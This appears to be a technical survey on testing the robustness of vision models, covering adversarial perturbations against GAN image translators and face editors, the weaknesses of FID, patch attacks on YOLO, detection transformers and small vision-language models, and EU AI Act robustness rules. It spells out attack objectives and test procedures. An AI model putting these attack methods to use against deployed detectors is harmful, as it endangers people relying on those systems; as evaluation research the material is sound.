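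Night pictures usually show less detail than day pictures, so the night-to-day generator is more likely to learn to use faint patterns in its input. The day-to-night generator is probably less sensitive to such patterns, but it may add them to its output. A YOLO model trained on that output could learn to rely on patterns that are absent from real night photographs. Bashkirova and colleagues also found hidden information when CycleGAN translated between two computer-generated actors, where neither kind of image was more detailed, so neither direction can be assumed safe.

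*Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) shows that the signal also appears outside maps and streets, in generated microscope images of cell nuclei. *StegoGAN* (2024) uses the signal to handle objects that exist in only one of the two kinds of image, so that the generator doesn't invent realistic but false details.

### Driving scenes

Wang, Cho and Yoon (2020), in *Deceiving Image-to-Image Translation Networks for Autonomous Driving with Adversarial Perturbations*, measured the damage by whether a second network could still label the generated images. They used a pix2pix generator that turns label maps, in which each colour stands for a class such as road or car, into street photographs. The second network, FCN-8s, then labelled every pixel of those photographs.

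One of their attacks moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. FCN-8s, the next program in the chain, labelled 66% of pixels correctly in normal generated photographs. This fell to 37% at the weakest attack setting and 30% at the strongest. The average perceptual distance (LPIPS) from the real photographs was 0.32 for normal outputs and between 0.42 and 0.44 at all four attack settings, so it hardly reflected the drop in labelling accuracy between the weakest and strongest settings.

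Wang, Cho and Yoon also rotated, shifted and shrank the inputs, which a badly mounted camera could do by accident. In their example pictures, people and vehicles disappeared from street scenes, and a rotation of 2° disrupted the translation between horses and zebras. The paper gives no failure rate for these changes. The researchers filled the empty edges with black, so the black areas may have caused some of the failures. A tester can check this by cropping the rotated picture to remove the edges.

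The paper's universal perturbations are harder to interpret. Their L∞ limits run from 10 to 2,000, but pixel values in an ordinary image can differ by at most 255, so limits of 500 and above don't restrict the perturbations. The paper reports a threshold at which the outputs look least natural, but differences between limits above 255 can't support that claim.

### Face editing in 2025 and 2026

Most recent attacks on image-to-image generators come from research on protecting photographs from being edited. Researchers in this field call the perturbation a "proactive defence", but for someone testing the generator it is an attack.

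The 0.05 threshold from 2020 is still in use. *Defending Deepfake via Texture Feature Perturbation* (2025) compares five methods on several face editors and counts an output as disrupted when its L2 error is at least 0.05. One method disrupted 100% of StarGAN's outputs but only 0.07% of AttGAN's and 0.04% of HiSD's. The share of disrupted outputs can also be unstable when errors are near the threshold. Another method had a higher average error on StarGAN than on AttGAN (0.045 against 0.041) but disrupted a smaller share of StarGAN's outputs (35.46% against 42.82%).

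Perturbations have become harder to see. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Defense* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports a 100% success rate against edits of facial attributes with an input PSNR above 40 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of at most 2.6 levels out of 255. By comparison, an ε of 0.05 used in full on every pixel value would give a PSNR of only 32 decibels. The attack, GRASP, combines a loss for ruining the output with two losses for keeping the input natural. When the gradients of two losses conflict, GRASP removes the conflicting part of each before taking a step.

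An attack that disrupts one generator may barely affect another. *Disruptive Attacks on Face Swapping via Low-Frequency Perceptual Perturbations* (2025) tests six attack methods on photographs from the LFW face collection. The 2020 method by Ruiz and colleagues disrupted 41.06% of outputs from StarGAN v2, but only 0.09% from SimSwap, which puts one person's face on another's head. A newer method, DF-RAP, disrupted 97.64% of SimSwap's outputs, but only 0.54% of those from InfoSwap, another face-swapping model. The paper's own method did better overall, with rates from 40.28% to 87.36% on five generators. Its success rate rose from 0.17% at an intensity setting of 0.02 to 80.65% at 0.05, so a test at a single intensity could have found either almost complete robustness or severe weakness.

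The gap between generators remains in 2026. *Diffusion-Guided Adversarial Perturbation Injection for Generalizable Defense Against Facial Manipulations* (2026) reports white-box tests in which an existing method's success rate ranged from 70.0% to 100% across four face-manipulation models.

In a benchmark published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Baek and colleagues tried to make such results comparable. They ran seven methods on eight generators, including StarGAN, SimSwap and newer diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise in many steps. They also tested whether perturbations survive JPEG compression and blur. Their main finding is that the methods with the best white-box scores often overfit to one generator and protect poorly against others.

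They also found that image scores and identity scores can lead to opposite conclusions. A generated face may differ greatly in its pixels yet still be recognisable as the same person, or look normal but resemble someone else. Face recognition software can measure the second kind of failure, but generators alter identity somewhat even without an attack. Baek and colleagues correct for this with a ratio:

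CIDR = 1 − (identity distance without the perturbation / identity distance with it)

Both distances compare the original photograph with the generated one. If the generator normally causes an identity distance of 0.3 and the perturbation raises it to 0.4, the ratio is 0.25. An uncorrected score of 0.4 would include the distance that the generator causes without the perturbation. The same correction would help in a factory test because a generator may already lose some vehicles or defects on clean images.

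### Medical staining and industrial use

Applied work has not adopted these attack tests to the same extent. *Where the Cost Falls* (2026), a guide for engineers who want to stabilise CycleGAN, describes the model as a standard building block in applied pipelines. It warns that fine details such as texture placement can drift, which harms the programs that use the images next. It focuses on unstable training rather than attacks on the finished model.

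Virtual staining shows why a wrong output can be hard to notice. Pathologists add chemical stains to tissue to make its structures visible, and a generator can imitate the result from a picture of tissue without that stain. Smart Lab's *Generative AI for misalignment-resistant virtual staining to accelerate histopathology workflows* (2026) describes a blinded test in which experienced pathologists told virtual stains from chemical ones with about 52% accuracy, hardly better than guessing. This is a success for normal images, but it also means that a pathologist would be unlikely to notice if a perturbation changed the stain but kept the picture realistic.

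The usual image scores may also miss the change. *Leveraging Adversarial Learning for Pathological Fidelity in Virtual Staining* (2025) argues that SSIM and PSNR are not robust enough to judge virtually stained images. Smart Lab tested its model on severely misaligned tissue images, which is a different problem from a worst-case perturbation. No small-perturbation attacks on virtual staining or on GANs for industrial inspection appear to have been published in 2025 or 2026.

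### A test for the day-to-night generator

The failure named in the plan is a vehicle that disappears from a believable night picture. Maximising pixel distance is the wrong attack for this, because it will mostly produce ruined pictures that an engineer would discard. A better attack connects the generator to a vehicle detector and applies TOG's vanishing loss to the detector's scores:

minimise over δ: −Σ log(1 − Cᵢ(G(x + δ))), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

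Here Cᵢ is the detector's confidence in candidate box i. The detector's weights stay fixed, and backpropagation carries the gradient through the detector and then the generator to the pixels of the day photograph.

The perturbation in this attack may pass through the generator and fool the detector while the car remains plainly visible in the night picture. The tester should therefore have a person, or at least a detector with a different design, look for each vehicle the first detector misses. The person should also judge whether the picture looks like a normal night scene.

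For each intensity in the plan, the tester should run the attack from several random starts and save the perturbed day photograph as an ordinary image file before generating the final night picture. The test also needs two controls, the unperturbed photograph and the same photograph with random noise of the same L∞ size as the attack. The score is the share of vehicles visible in the normal night picture that are missing from the attacked one, provided the attacked picture is still believable. If noise alone makes vehicles disappear, the generator is unsuitable for producing training data even without an attack.

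## Testing GANs that generate from random codes

A generator such as StyleGAN starts from a latent code, so there is no original photograph to compare with its output. A large change in the picture may also be intended when the code changes. If a factory uses StyleGAN to make extra pictures of cracked bolts, a new code should move the crack or change the lighting. The tester therefore has to write down what must not change, for example that every picture shows a believable bolt with one visible crack.

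A test of perturbed codes can ask three things, each of which needs its own measurement:

- How fast does the picture change as the code changes?
- Do some codes give broken pictures?
- Does a shifted set of codes lower the quality of the pictures as a whole?

All three concern a generator that has already been trained. *Robust GANs against Dishonest Adversaries* (Xu, Li and Jegelka, 2018) uses "robust" differently, to describe a generator that still learns when the discriminator's feedback is falsified during training.

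### How fast the picture changes

The matrix J used above for image-to-image generators is called the Jacobian, and it works for latent codes too. *Is Generator Conditioning Causally Related to GAN Performance?* (Odena, Buckman and colleagues, 2018) studies the matrix JᵀJ, whose eigenvectors are directions in which the code can move. A tiny step of length s along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes the picture by about √λ · s, measured in L2. If the largest eigenvalue is 10,000 and the smallest is 1, a step of 0.01 changes the picture by about 1 along the first eigenvector and 0.01 along the second. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, here 10,000, is the condition number.

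Odena and colleagues trained ten GANs on handwritten digits, identical except for their random starting weights. The four with the lowest average condition numbers also had the four best quality scores. Those with high condition numbers often failed to produce one of the ten digits in 360 samples. However, the condition number only compares sensitivity between directions, so a generator that becomes twice as sensitive in every direction keeps the same condition number.

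Perceptual path length (PPL) measures the speed itself. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), the original StyleGAN paper, defines it as

PPL = E[ d(G(z_t), G(z_t+h)) / h² ], with h = 0.0001

Here z_t is a point on the arc between two random codes, z_t+h is a point slightly further along, and d is a learned perceptual distance similar to LPIPS. The formula divides by h² because d grows with the square of the step. The average covers 100,000 samples.

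A PPL value means little unless the reader knows which code the tester perturbed and what the pictures show. A tester can perturb either StyleGAN's input code z or the intermediate code w that its first layers produce. One generator in the paper had a PPL of 896 for z and 325 for w. For w, StyleGAN2 scored 145 on faces and 416 on cars. A lower value is not always better, since a generator that returned the same picture for every code would score zero.

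### Codes that give broken pictures

Pictures that change quickly when the code changes are often poor. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019), which introduced StyleGAN2, measures PPL for individual cat pictures and finds that it tends to be low for good pictures and high for poor ones. The paper's hypothesis, which fits the data, is that the discriminator penalises broken pictures during training, so the generator stretches the regions of codes that give good pictures. This squeezes the broken ones into small regions where the output changes rapidly.

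*Learning disconnected manifolds* (2020) gives a second reason. A generator's output changes continuously with its code, so if some codes produce a 0 and others a 6, the codes between them have to produce something in between. The generator can only make this border region narrow, which makes the output change quickly there. The paper estimates the sensitivity at a code z by adding small random perturbations eᵢ with standard deviation σ:

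sensitivity(z) ≈ (1/N) Σ ‖G(z + eᵢ) − G(z)‖² / σ²

Ten perturbations per code, with σ between 0.0001 and 0.01, gave consistent results. The next table shows the effect of discarding a digit generator's most sensitive codes. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, and recall is the share of real images that lie close to generated ones.

| Codes kept | Precision | Recall | FID (lower is better) |
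|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.2 | 93.7 | 24.3 |
| Least sensitive 90% | 92.5 | 92.9 | 26.9 |
| Least sensitive 80% | 93.3 | 91.8 | 33.1 |

Discarding sensitive codes removed some ambiguous digits but also reduced variety. FID got worse, so a tester who looked only at FID would have kept the sensitive codes.

The StyleGAN2 paper estimates that perhaps 0.1% of the original StyleGAN's pictures were severely corrupted. At that rate, someone who looks at 100 random pictures has about a 10% chance of seeing a corrupted one, and needs to look at about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Looking at the most sensitive pictures first should find the corrupted ones sooner.

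### What FID measures

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) scores a whole set of pictures. Software passes the real and generated pictures through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and keeps 2,048 internal values, or features, for each. It then compares the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the two sets:

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

The subscripts r and g stand for real and generated, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Suppose the feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in the real pictures.

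| Generated set | Mean | Standard deviation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Too uniform | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Too varied | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Half the pictures at 8, half at 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The first three sets have the same FID, although their faults differ. The last set has a perfect FID but contains no picture near the average of the real pictures.

FID also depends on the number of pictures. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) compared subsets of real ImageNet photographs with the full collection and got an FID of 4.13 for 10,000 photographs and 0.85 for 50,000. A tester who generates fewer perturbed pictures than clean ones will therefore get a higher (worse) FID for the perturbed pictures even if the perturbation has no effect.

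The StyleGAN paper tested unusual combinations of codes by generating each face from several codes, each controlling different layers, and measuring the FID of the resulting images. For a generator trained only on single codes, FID rose from 4.42 with one code to 8.22 with two and 17.41 with four. For a generator trained with mixed codes in 90% of examples, the corresponding scores were 4.40, 5.11 and 9.03.

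### Attacks on FID and on StyleGAN2

The main study of deliberately perturbed codes is *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, by Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022). They first attacked FID without a generator, running 100 steps of PGD on each ImageNet photograph to push its Inception features as far as possible from their original values. Each pixel changed by at most 0.01, presumably on a 0-to-1 scale (about 2.55 out of 255). The photographs looked the same, but their FID from the originals rose from 0 to 7,929. In a second attack, they adjusted random noise until its features matched those of real photographs. The result still looked like noise but had an FID of 1.05, which would be an excellent score for a generator.

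Next, they attacked StyleGAN2, trained on faces, by changing its codes so that the features of each generated face moved away from those of a real one. They measured FID on 70,000 faces each time. Changing the input codes z raised FID from 2.65 to 31.68. Changing the intermediate codes w, with only 20 steps to save computing time, raised it from 2.54 to 6.4, though another part of the paper gives the starting value as 2.65. Both attacks produced faces with visible artifacts.

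Alfarra and colleagues blame Inception for much of the problem. Their remedy, R-FID, uses the FID formula but replaces Inception with a copy that they trained to resist small pixel perturbations. They then repeated the attacks, this time against R-FID. The table shows results for the more strongly trained of their two versions.

| What the attack changed | FID before → after | R-FID before → after |
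|---|---|---|
| Pixels of ImageNet photographs, by at most 0.01 | 0 → 7,929 | 0 → 4.5 |
| StyleGAN2's input codes z | 2.65 → 31.68 | 113.8 → 162.8 |
| StyleGAN2's intermediate codes w | 2.54 → 6.4 | 113.8 → 114.3 |

### A fragile generator or a fragile score?

When a perturbed code raises FID, the generator may have produced worse pictures, or Inception may have reacted to a pattern too faint to see. The pixel attack shows that Inception's sensitivity alone can raise FID greatly, and the artifacts in the faces show that StyleGAN2 is fragile too. The rise in FID from 2.54 to 6.4 probably reflects both effects, but the published numbers don't show how much each contributed.

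The two scores in that row come from different pictures, because each attack aimed at its own score, so R-FID's small change, from 113.8 to 114.3, does not show that the generator was fine and FID was at fault. The R-FID attack also visibly damaged the faces. Alfarra and colleagues count this in R-FID's favour, since an attacker has to spoil the pictures to move the score at all. For someone testing a generator, it is a serious drawback, because the score rose by only 0.4% when the pictures became clearly worse.

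Percentages also make R-FID look more stable than it is, because it starts so high. Under the attack on z, FID rose about twelvefold and R-FID by only 43%, but R-FID rose by 49 points and FID by 29. R-FID's starting value of 113.8 is strangely high for StyleGAN2's convincing faces, since R-FID between two halves of the real face collection is 0.006. In a separate test on ImageNet, R-FID between noisy photographs and the originals reached 113.8 only when the random noise had a standard deviation of between 0.2 and 0.3. The comparison is rough because the two collections differ, but it suggests that R-FID reacts strongly to something in generated pictures that people hardly notice.

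R-FID does work against faint pixel noise, and the attack that made noise score as "good" pictures only reached an R-FID of 340, which is very poor. R-FID is therefore useful as an additional check, but it can't replace looking at the pictures.

One of the paper's criticisms of FID is weaker than it looks. Truncation, a common trick that pulls StyleGAN2's codes towards their average, gives cleaner faces but raised FID from 2.65 to 21.81. Alfarra and colleagues treat this rise as an error in the metric, but truncation also makes the faces more alike, and FID is supposed to penalise a loss of variety.

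### Later work on FID

R-FID changes the network but still reduces each set to a mean and a covariance. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) proves that any score based only on these two summaries is zero for some pairs of different sets, as in the last row of the one-feature example. Chen also optimised 512 small noise images to match the mean and covariance of ImageNet features. The noise images had an FID of 24.7, while 512 real photographs had 58.6.

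Researchers who train generators to lower FID directly have found the same weakness. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator deliberately trained until it had an FID of 2.09 and obvious artifacts. Several recent generators have a lower (better) FID than the 1.68 of real validation photographs, even though people can still tell the generated images from real ones. *AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a single visible noise pattern that improved a generator's FID from 3.31 to 2.56 when added to every image.

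Yang and colleagues propose dividing the distance in each of six feature networks by the distance for real validation photographs, then averaging the results. Real photographs score 1 by definition, and the generator with the artifacts scored 50.66. They caution that some flaws probably escape all six networks. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) gives a reason: networks trained to recognise objects learn to ignore differences in texture and sharpness, and replacing Inception with a newer recognition network does not change this. Texture may matter most for cracked bolts.

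Vashist and colleagues score each picture separately, by the distance from its features to those of the nearest real pictures. To test the method, they converted 5,000 photographs into latent codes, added noise to the codes and converted them back into pictures. As the noise grew from 0.10 to 0.225, the pictures became visibly worse. Precision and recall stayed at or near 1.00, while the average distance rose from 31.4 to 35.0. The test was easy because the real pictures included the undamaged version of each photograph. The method's main advantage for a tester is that it identifies individual bad pictures.

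### A procedure for the cracked-bolt generator

1. Draw 10,000 random codes z and perturb each by a stated fraction r of the codes' spread, for example 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A convenient formula is z′ = √(1 − r²) · z + r · n, where n is a new random code. At r = 0.1, this moves a code by about 2.3, compared with a typical code length of 22.6.

2. Score each pair of pictures. Record the LPIPS between them, the sensitivity at z, and the distance from the perturbed picture to the nearest real one. Then have a person look at the worst 1% on each measure and at a random sample, and count the pictures without a believable bolt and a visible crack. The same count for the unperturbed pictures is the baseline.

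3. Perturb the intermediate codes as well if users or editing software can change them. The numbers in w vary together, so independent noise would produce combinations that the generator never meets in normal use. Adding r · (wₐ − w_b)/√2, where wₐ and w_b come from two other random codes, keeps the natural pattern of variation.

4. Score the whole set with FID and with at least one score based on a different network. Use the same number of pictures, the same real pictures and the same file format throughout. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) notes that resizing methods and JPEG compression can change FID, sometimes even improving it for degraded images.

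5. Compare two clean sets made from different random codes. The gap between them shows how much the scores vary by chance.

If z and n are standard random codes, the formula in step 1 makes z′ one too, so the perturbed set follows the same distribution as the clean set. The FID of the two sets can then differ only by chance, however badly individual pictures change, so an unchanged FID is not evidence of robustness. FID becomes informative when the perturbation changes the distribution of the codes, as the changes in step 3, mixed codes and Alfarra and colleagues' attacks all do.

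For an attack on the codes, the tester should calculate every set score on the same attacked pictures, including scores the attack did not target. If only the targeted score gets worse and people see no difference, the score is probably at fault. If people see damage, the generator is at fault, regardless of the scores.

If the generated pictures will be used to train a defect detector, that detector's accuracy matters more than any of these scores. The tester can train it on real pictures alone, on real pictures plus clean generated ones, and on real pictures plus perturbed generated ones, then count the cracks each version misses in real pictures kept out of training. Each version needs several training runs because results vary from run to run. The perturbed pictures also need new bounding boxes, because a small change to the code can move the crack. A detector trained with the old boxes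 would learn from wrong labels, and the resulting errors would look like a fault in the generator.

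## Whether YOLO and GAN results hold for other vision models

Gradient attacks, printed patches and degraded images can test almost any vision model. But scores measured on a YOLO detector or a GAN poorly predict how a different kind of model will perform, and sometimes even how the next YOLO version will.

### What the two families still represent

YOLO models are a sensible place to start because anyone can download their weights, and testers can try to reproduce results from years of published attacks. The models are also small, with 9.5 million weights each in YOLO11s and YOLO26s, while compact vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture, have more than a billion. *YOLO26* (2025) reports Ultralytics' speed measurements, which show that YOLO26 balances speed and accuracy better than the transformer-based RT-DETR. Ultralytics measured speed on an Nvidia T4, a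 server card, so the advantage may differ on a small factory computer.

GANs are fast too, because they produce a picture in one pass. Diffusion models, the main alternative, need many steps. According to *Harnessing Diffusion-Yielded Score Priors for Image Restoration* (2025), the best diffusion models for restoring images took about 20 seconds for a 1080p picture and nearly three minutes for a 4K one. Two GANs that enlarge pictures also had the best LPIPS scores on every dataset tested in *SupResDiffGAN a new approach for the Super-Resolution task* (2025).

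But neither family leads its field any more. A second paper titled *YOLO26* (2026) lists a transformer-based detector, RF-DETR, at 59.9 mAP on COCO, compared with 57.5 for the largest YOLO26. Open-vocabulary detectors find whatever object a user names in words, so they need no retraining for a new class. In image generation and restoration, diffusion models have largely replaced GANs because they train more reliably and produce better, more varied images.

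Robustness research has been slow to move from GANs to diffusion models. *Diffusion-Guided Adversarial Perturbation Injection for Generalizable Defense Against Facial Manipulations* lists nine earlier methods of protecting photographs from face manipulation, and all nine target only GANs. The list is selective, since other researchers were already perturbing the inputs of diffusion models in 2023.

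### Eleven models and one kind of patch

Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, compared six detectors with five vision-language models small enough for portable devices. They computed a separate adversarial patch for each model, using that model's own weights and 1,324 photographs that each contained one person. Their software pasted the patch on the middle of the person, making each side half as long as the shorter side of the person's bounding box. It also varied the rotation and brightness during training. The main test used 331 other photographs. "Physical" in the title refers to the kind of attacker the researchers had in mind, as they did not print any patches.

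As a control, they repeated the test with a plain grey square in place of the adversarial patch. Their conditional attack success rate covers only the photographs in which the model still finds the person behind the square. It is the share of those in which the adversarial patch makes the model miss the person, meaning that no reported box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the person.

Suppose a model finds the person in 300 of the 331 photographs with the grey square, and the patch makes it fail in 150 of those 300. The conditional rate is 50%. If the model also fails on the other 31 photographs with the patch, counting those failures as effects of the patch raises the rate to 55%, even though the model also misses those people with the grey square.

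The table shows this rate, in percent, at different confidence cut-offs. The standard cut-off was 0.5 for the first three detectors and 0.3 for the last three, which are open-vocabulary.

| Cut-off | YOLO11s | YOLO26s | RT-DETRv2 | YOLO-World | Grounding DINO Tiny | Grounding DINO Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67.2 | 40.7 | 34.7 | 11.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | – | – | – | 16.8 | 29.3 | 22.5 |
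| 0.25 | 73.1 | 56.7 | 49.8 | – | – | – |
| 0.3 | – | – | – | 18.2 | 63.6 | 54.9 |
| 0.4 | – | – | – | 23.1 | 81.2 | 77.4 |
| 0.5 | 78.3 | 65.3 | 61.9 | – | – | – |
| 0.7 | 83.8 | 67.9 | 68.6 | – | – | – |

Grounding DINO Tiny looks extremely robust at a confidence cut-off of 0.1 and extremely vulnerable at 0.4. The patch often lowers the confidence of the boxes around the person without removing them, so they still count as detections at a low cut-off. The ranking of detectors can also change with the cut-off, even when their confidence is read on the same scale. RT-DETRv2 did 6 points better than YOLO26s at 0.1 and slightly worse at 0.7. With at most 331 photographs, each rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the 3.4-point gap between the two at 0.5 is weak evidence of which is more robust.

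A low cut-off also lets through more false boxes, and the test does not penalise them. If a detector reports dozens of doubtful boxes, one of them is likely to fit the person. The paper also does not say whether the grey-square photographs were selected again at each cut-off. If they were not, some failures at 0.7 may be people whom the detector had already found behind the grey square with a confidence of only 0.6.

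### Why the scores are hard to compare

A confidence of 0.3 means different things in different models. It is the score for the class "person" in a YOLO detector, but in Grounding DINO it measures how well an image region matches the word "person". Vision-language models give no such score and usually return a single box, while a detector may return many and so have more chances to find the object. A fairer test would set each detector's cut-off so that it produces as many false boxes per clean image as the vision-language model does.

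The attacks also differ. The patch suppresses the highest confidence or text-match score in detectors, whereas it makes vision-language models less likely to begin writing a box. This works poorly on the three of the five vision-language models that write coordinates as ordinary text. Their failure rates ranged from 9.2% to 20.1%, while the other two failed in more than half of cases.

Those low rates probably overstate the models' robustness. The patch for MiniCPM-V 4.6 succeeded in 9.2% of cases with the written instruction used to train it, but in 42.7% with a reworded one. Since the patch worked far better with an instruction it was not trained on, the lower rate does not reflect the worst case. Liang and colleagues conclude that vision-language models can be as vulnerable as detectors. Their results support this conclusion, but not a ranking of the individual models.

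Models also differ in how they fail. When a patch caused YOLO11s or YOLO26s to fail, the detector nearly always reported no person. Grounding DINO Tiny failed in 62.1% of cases on 999 street photographs from the Waymo driving collection that were not used to train the patches. It reported no box in only 8.8% of cases and put a box in the wrong place, sometimes on the patch itself, in the other 53.3%. Testers who plan only for YOLO's failures might count missing boxes and overlook misplaced ones.

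The ranking also changed on the Waymo photographs. The failure rate of YOLO26s fell from 65.3% to 38.7%, while that of RT-DETRv2 rose from 61.9% to 80.4%, so which of the two appears more robust depends on the photographs used.

### YOLO11 and RT-DETR on the same patches

*A Comparative Analysis of CNN and Vision Transformer Object Detectors* (Wang, Elhenawy and colleagues, 2026) compared YOLO11m and RT-DETR-50 on APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed adversarial patches.

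| Detector | mAP (out of 100) | Robust detections | Misclassifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 15 | 1,052 | 123 |
| RT-DETR-50 | 17 | 1,417 | 406 |

RT-DETR kept more correct detections but also misclassified more objects. Misclassifications made up 22% of its correct and misclassified detections combined, compared with 10% for YOLO11m. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between the two designs. Cut-offs could also partly explain it, since a detector that reports more boxes will usually have more correct detections and more misclassifications. The 2-point difference in mAP is between the detectors' accuracies with the patches present, so it does not show which detector lost more accuracy because of them.

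APRICOT's patches also predate both detectors and target older models, so this test measures how well those attacks transfer. It doesn't measure how either detector would do against a patch made for it.

### Transformers under white-box attack

DINO lost little accuracy under most of the transferred attacks in the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, but white-box results show that such tests can greatly overstate a model's robustness. Yahn attacked twelve detection transformers with AFOG, which uses PGD but also learns which parts of the image to change most. A second version, AFOG-V, is designed to make the detector miss every object.

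*Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on attention, the mechanism in a detection transformer that determines how much each part of the image draws on other parts. The attack does not use the detector's boxes while it runs. It changes pixels until the attention of the image parts inside detected objects follows a wrong pattern, such as spreading evenly over the whole picture.

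The table gives mAP on COCO. The white-box attacks used ten steps and an L∞ limit of 8/255.

| Detector | Clean | Transferred attacks | AFOG | AFOG-V | Attention attack (even spread) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 6.0–28.6 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | – | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 42.3–50.7 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.73 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | – | 12.2 | 4.1 | 11.56 |
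| DETA | 62.9 | – | 25.6 | 3.7 | – |

White-box attacks, which used the Swin-L detector's own weights, left it with no more than 7.3 mAP, while transferred attacks with twice the intensity left it with at least 42.3. Yahn took the transferred scores from other papers, so the set-ups may not match exactly, but the gap is far too large for that to explain. Random noise with the same limit left the detector at 56.2. The white-box scores apply at the image size the network receives, because resizing can disrupt a perturbation such as AFOG's.

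Transformers were not clearly more robust than YOLO. The AFOG attack lowered YOLOv3 from 83.4 to 2.3 mAP on VOC, whose photographs are easier than COCO's. It lowered EVA, a transformer with more than a billion weights, to 4.1 mAP on COCO.

DETA looks like an exception only under AFOG, where it kept 25.6 mAP. It kept just 3.7 under AFOG-V, so a tester who ran only the first attack would have greatly overestimated its robustness. Claims about which attack is strongest also depend on the version of AFOG tested. Jayasundara and colleagues report better results than AFOG on seven of eight detectors, but they compare their attack with the basic version. AFOG-V did more damage than their even-spread attack on all six DINO models. Another version of their attack, which reverses the order of attention, beat AFOG-V on Swin-L, leaving 1.44 mAP.

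Attacks can also transfer well when the surrogate is similar enough to the target. Perturbations computed on DINO with a ResNet-50 backbone reduced DETR, which has the same backbone, to 12.35 mAP. The low damage from older transferred attacks therefore reflects the choice of surrogate as much as any property of transformers.

### Degraded images carry over better

Results on ordinary image degradation seem to depend less on the type of detector. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* reports similar losses for RT-DETR and three YOLO versions. To check this for another pair of models, a tester should use the same image files for both, because severity numbers are not standardised.

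*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* measured how much different implementations of image degradations change COCO images. In one set, Gaussian blur at severity 1 made no measurable difference. Impulse noise made none at any of the five severities, so a detector tested on it would look perfectly robust.

### GANs and diffusion models

No published study appears to compare a GAN and a diffusion model of similar size, trained for the same editing task and attacked through the same input images. Tests that include both often use different criteria to score them. In the 2026 study of face manipulation, an attack on face editing counted as successful if the squared change in the output exceeded 0.05, whereas an attack on face swapping counted as successful if the similarity between the original and generated identities fell below 0.4. Success rates from the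 two tasks therefore can't show which generator is more robust.

The closest direct comparison comes from image compression. In *NIC-RobustBench*, Bychkov, Abud and colleagues (2025) attacked neural networks that compress and then reconstruct images. One of them, HiFiC, was trained as a GAN, and another, CDC, reconstructs the image with a diffusion model. They measured quality with VMAF, a score out of 100 designed to match human judgement. "Amplification" is the VMAF between the clean and attacked inputs minus the VMAF between their reconstructions, so scores of 95 for the inputs and 55 for the reconstructions give an amplification of 40. The last column shows how much the attacks changed the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of a YOLO11 detector run on the reconstructions, averaged over three compression settings.

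| Model | Amplification | Loss of reconstruction quality | Change in YOLO11's F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiFiC (GAN) | 15.6 | 6.1 | −0.029 |
| CDC (diffusion) | 40.1 | 23.9 | −0.031 |

The diffusion model did much worse on picture quality, but the effect on the detector was almost the same. Larger models were generally more vulnerable in this benchmark, and Bychkov and colleagues warn that size may explain part of the weakness of generative models. Size is unlikely to explain the gap between these two, since HiFiC has the most weights of any model tested. One model of each type is too few to judge either family, and compressing a picture is a different task from turning day into night.

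Many diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion, first convert the picture into a smaller latent representation, while others work directly on pixels. *Pixel is a Barrier* (2024) argues that the pixel models are more robust than results on latent models suggest. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) found that perturbations made on Stable Diffusion 1 transferred well to version 2, but not the other way round, and concluded that version 2 is more vulnerable. As with DINO, that inference is weak because the perturbations made on version 1 may simply be more transferable.

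*Make the Most of Everything* (2025) states that methods designed for GANs are difficult to apply directly to diffusion models. One difficulty is that a diffusion model can produce different images from the same input. A tester comparing clean and attacked outputs should therefore start both from the same random noise, then repeat the comparison with several other noise samples. Attacks on diffusion models also take more computation. If the generator takes 50 steps, an attack that follows the gradient through all of them needs roughly 50 passes through the network for each update, while an attack on a GAN needs one.

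## Setting a pass threshold for industrial use

A factory that has measured its detector's recall under noise, blur and attack still has to decide whether the result is good enough. The EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation set no minimum recall, no maximum loss of mAP and no attack intensity that a vision model must withstand. The main international standards also leave these thresholds to the maker, who has to derive them from the harm that a missed object would cause.

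### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the AI Act (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page) requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, which would include a failing lamp. They must also resist attackers, and makers must address threats such as adversarial examples "where appropriate".

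Article 15 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and how the maker measured it. It sets no matching requirement for robustness, so a maker could apparently meet the accuracy requirement by publishing only a score on unperturbed inputs. The article also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, so numbers may come later. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

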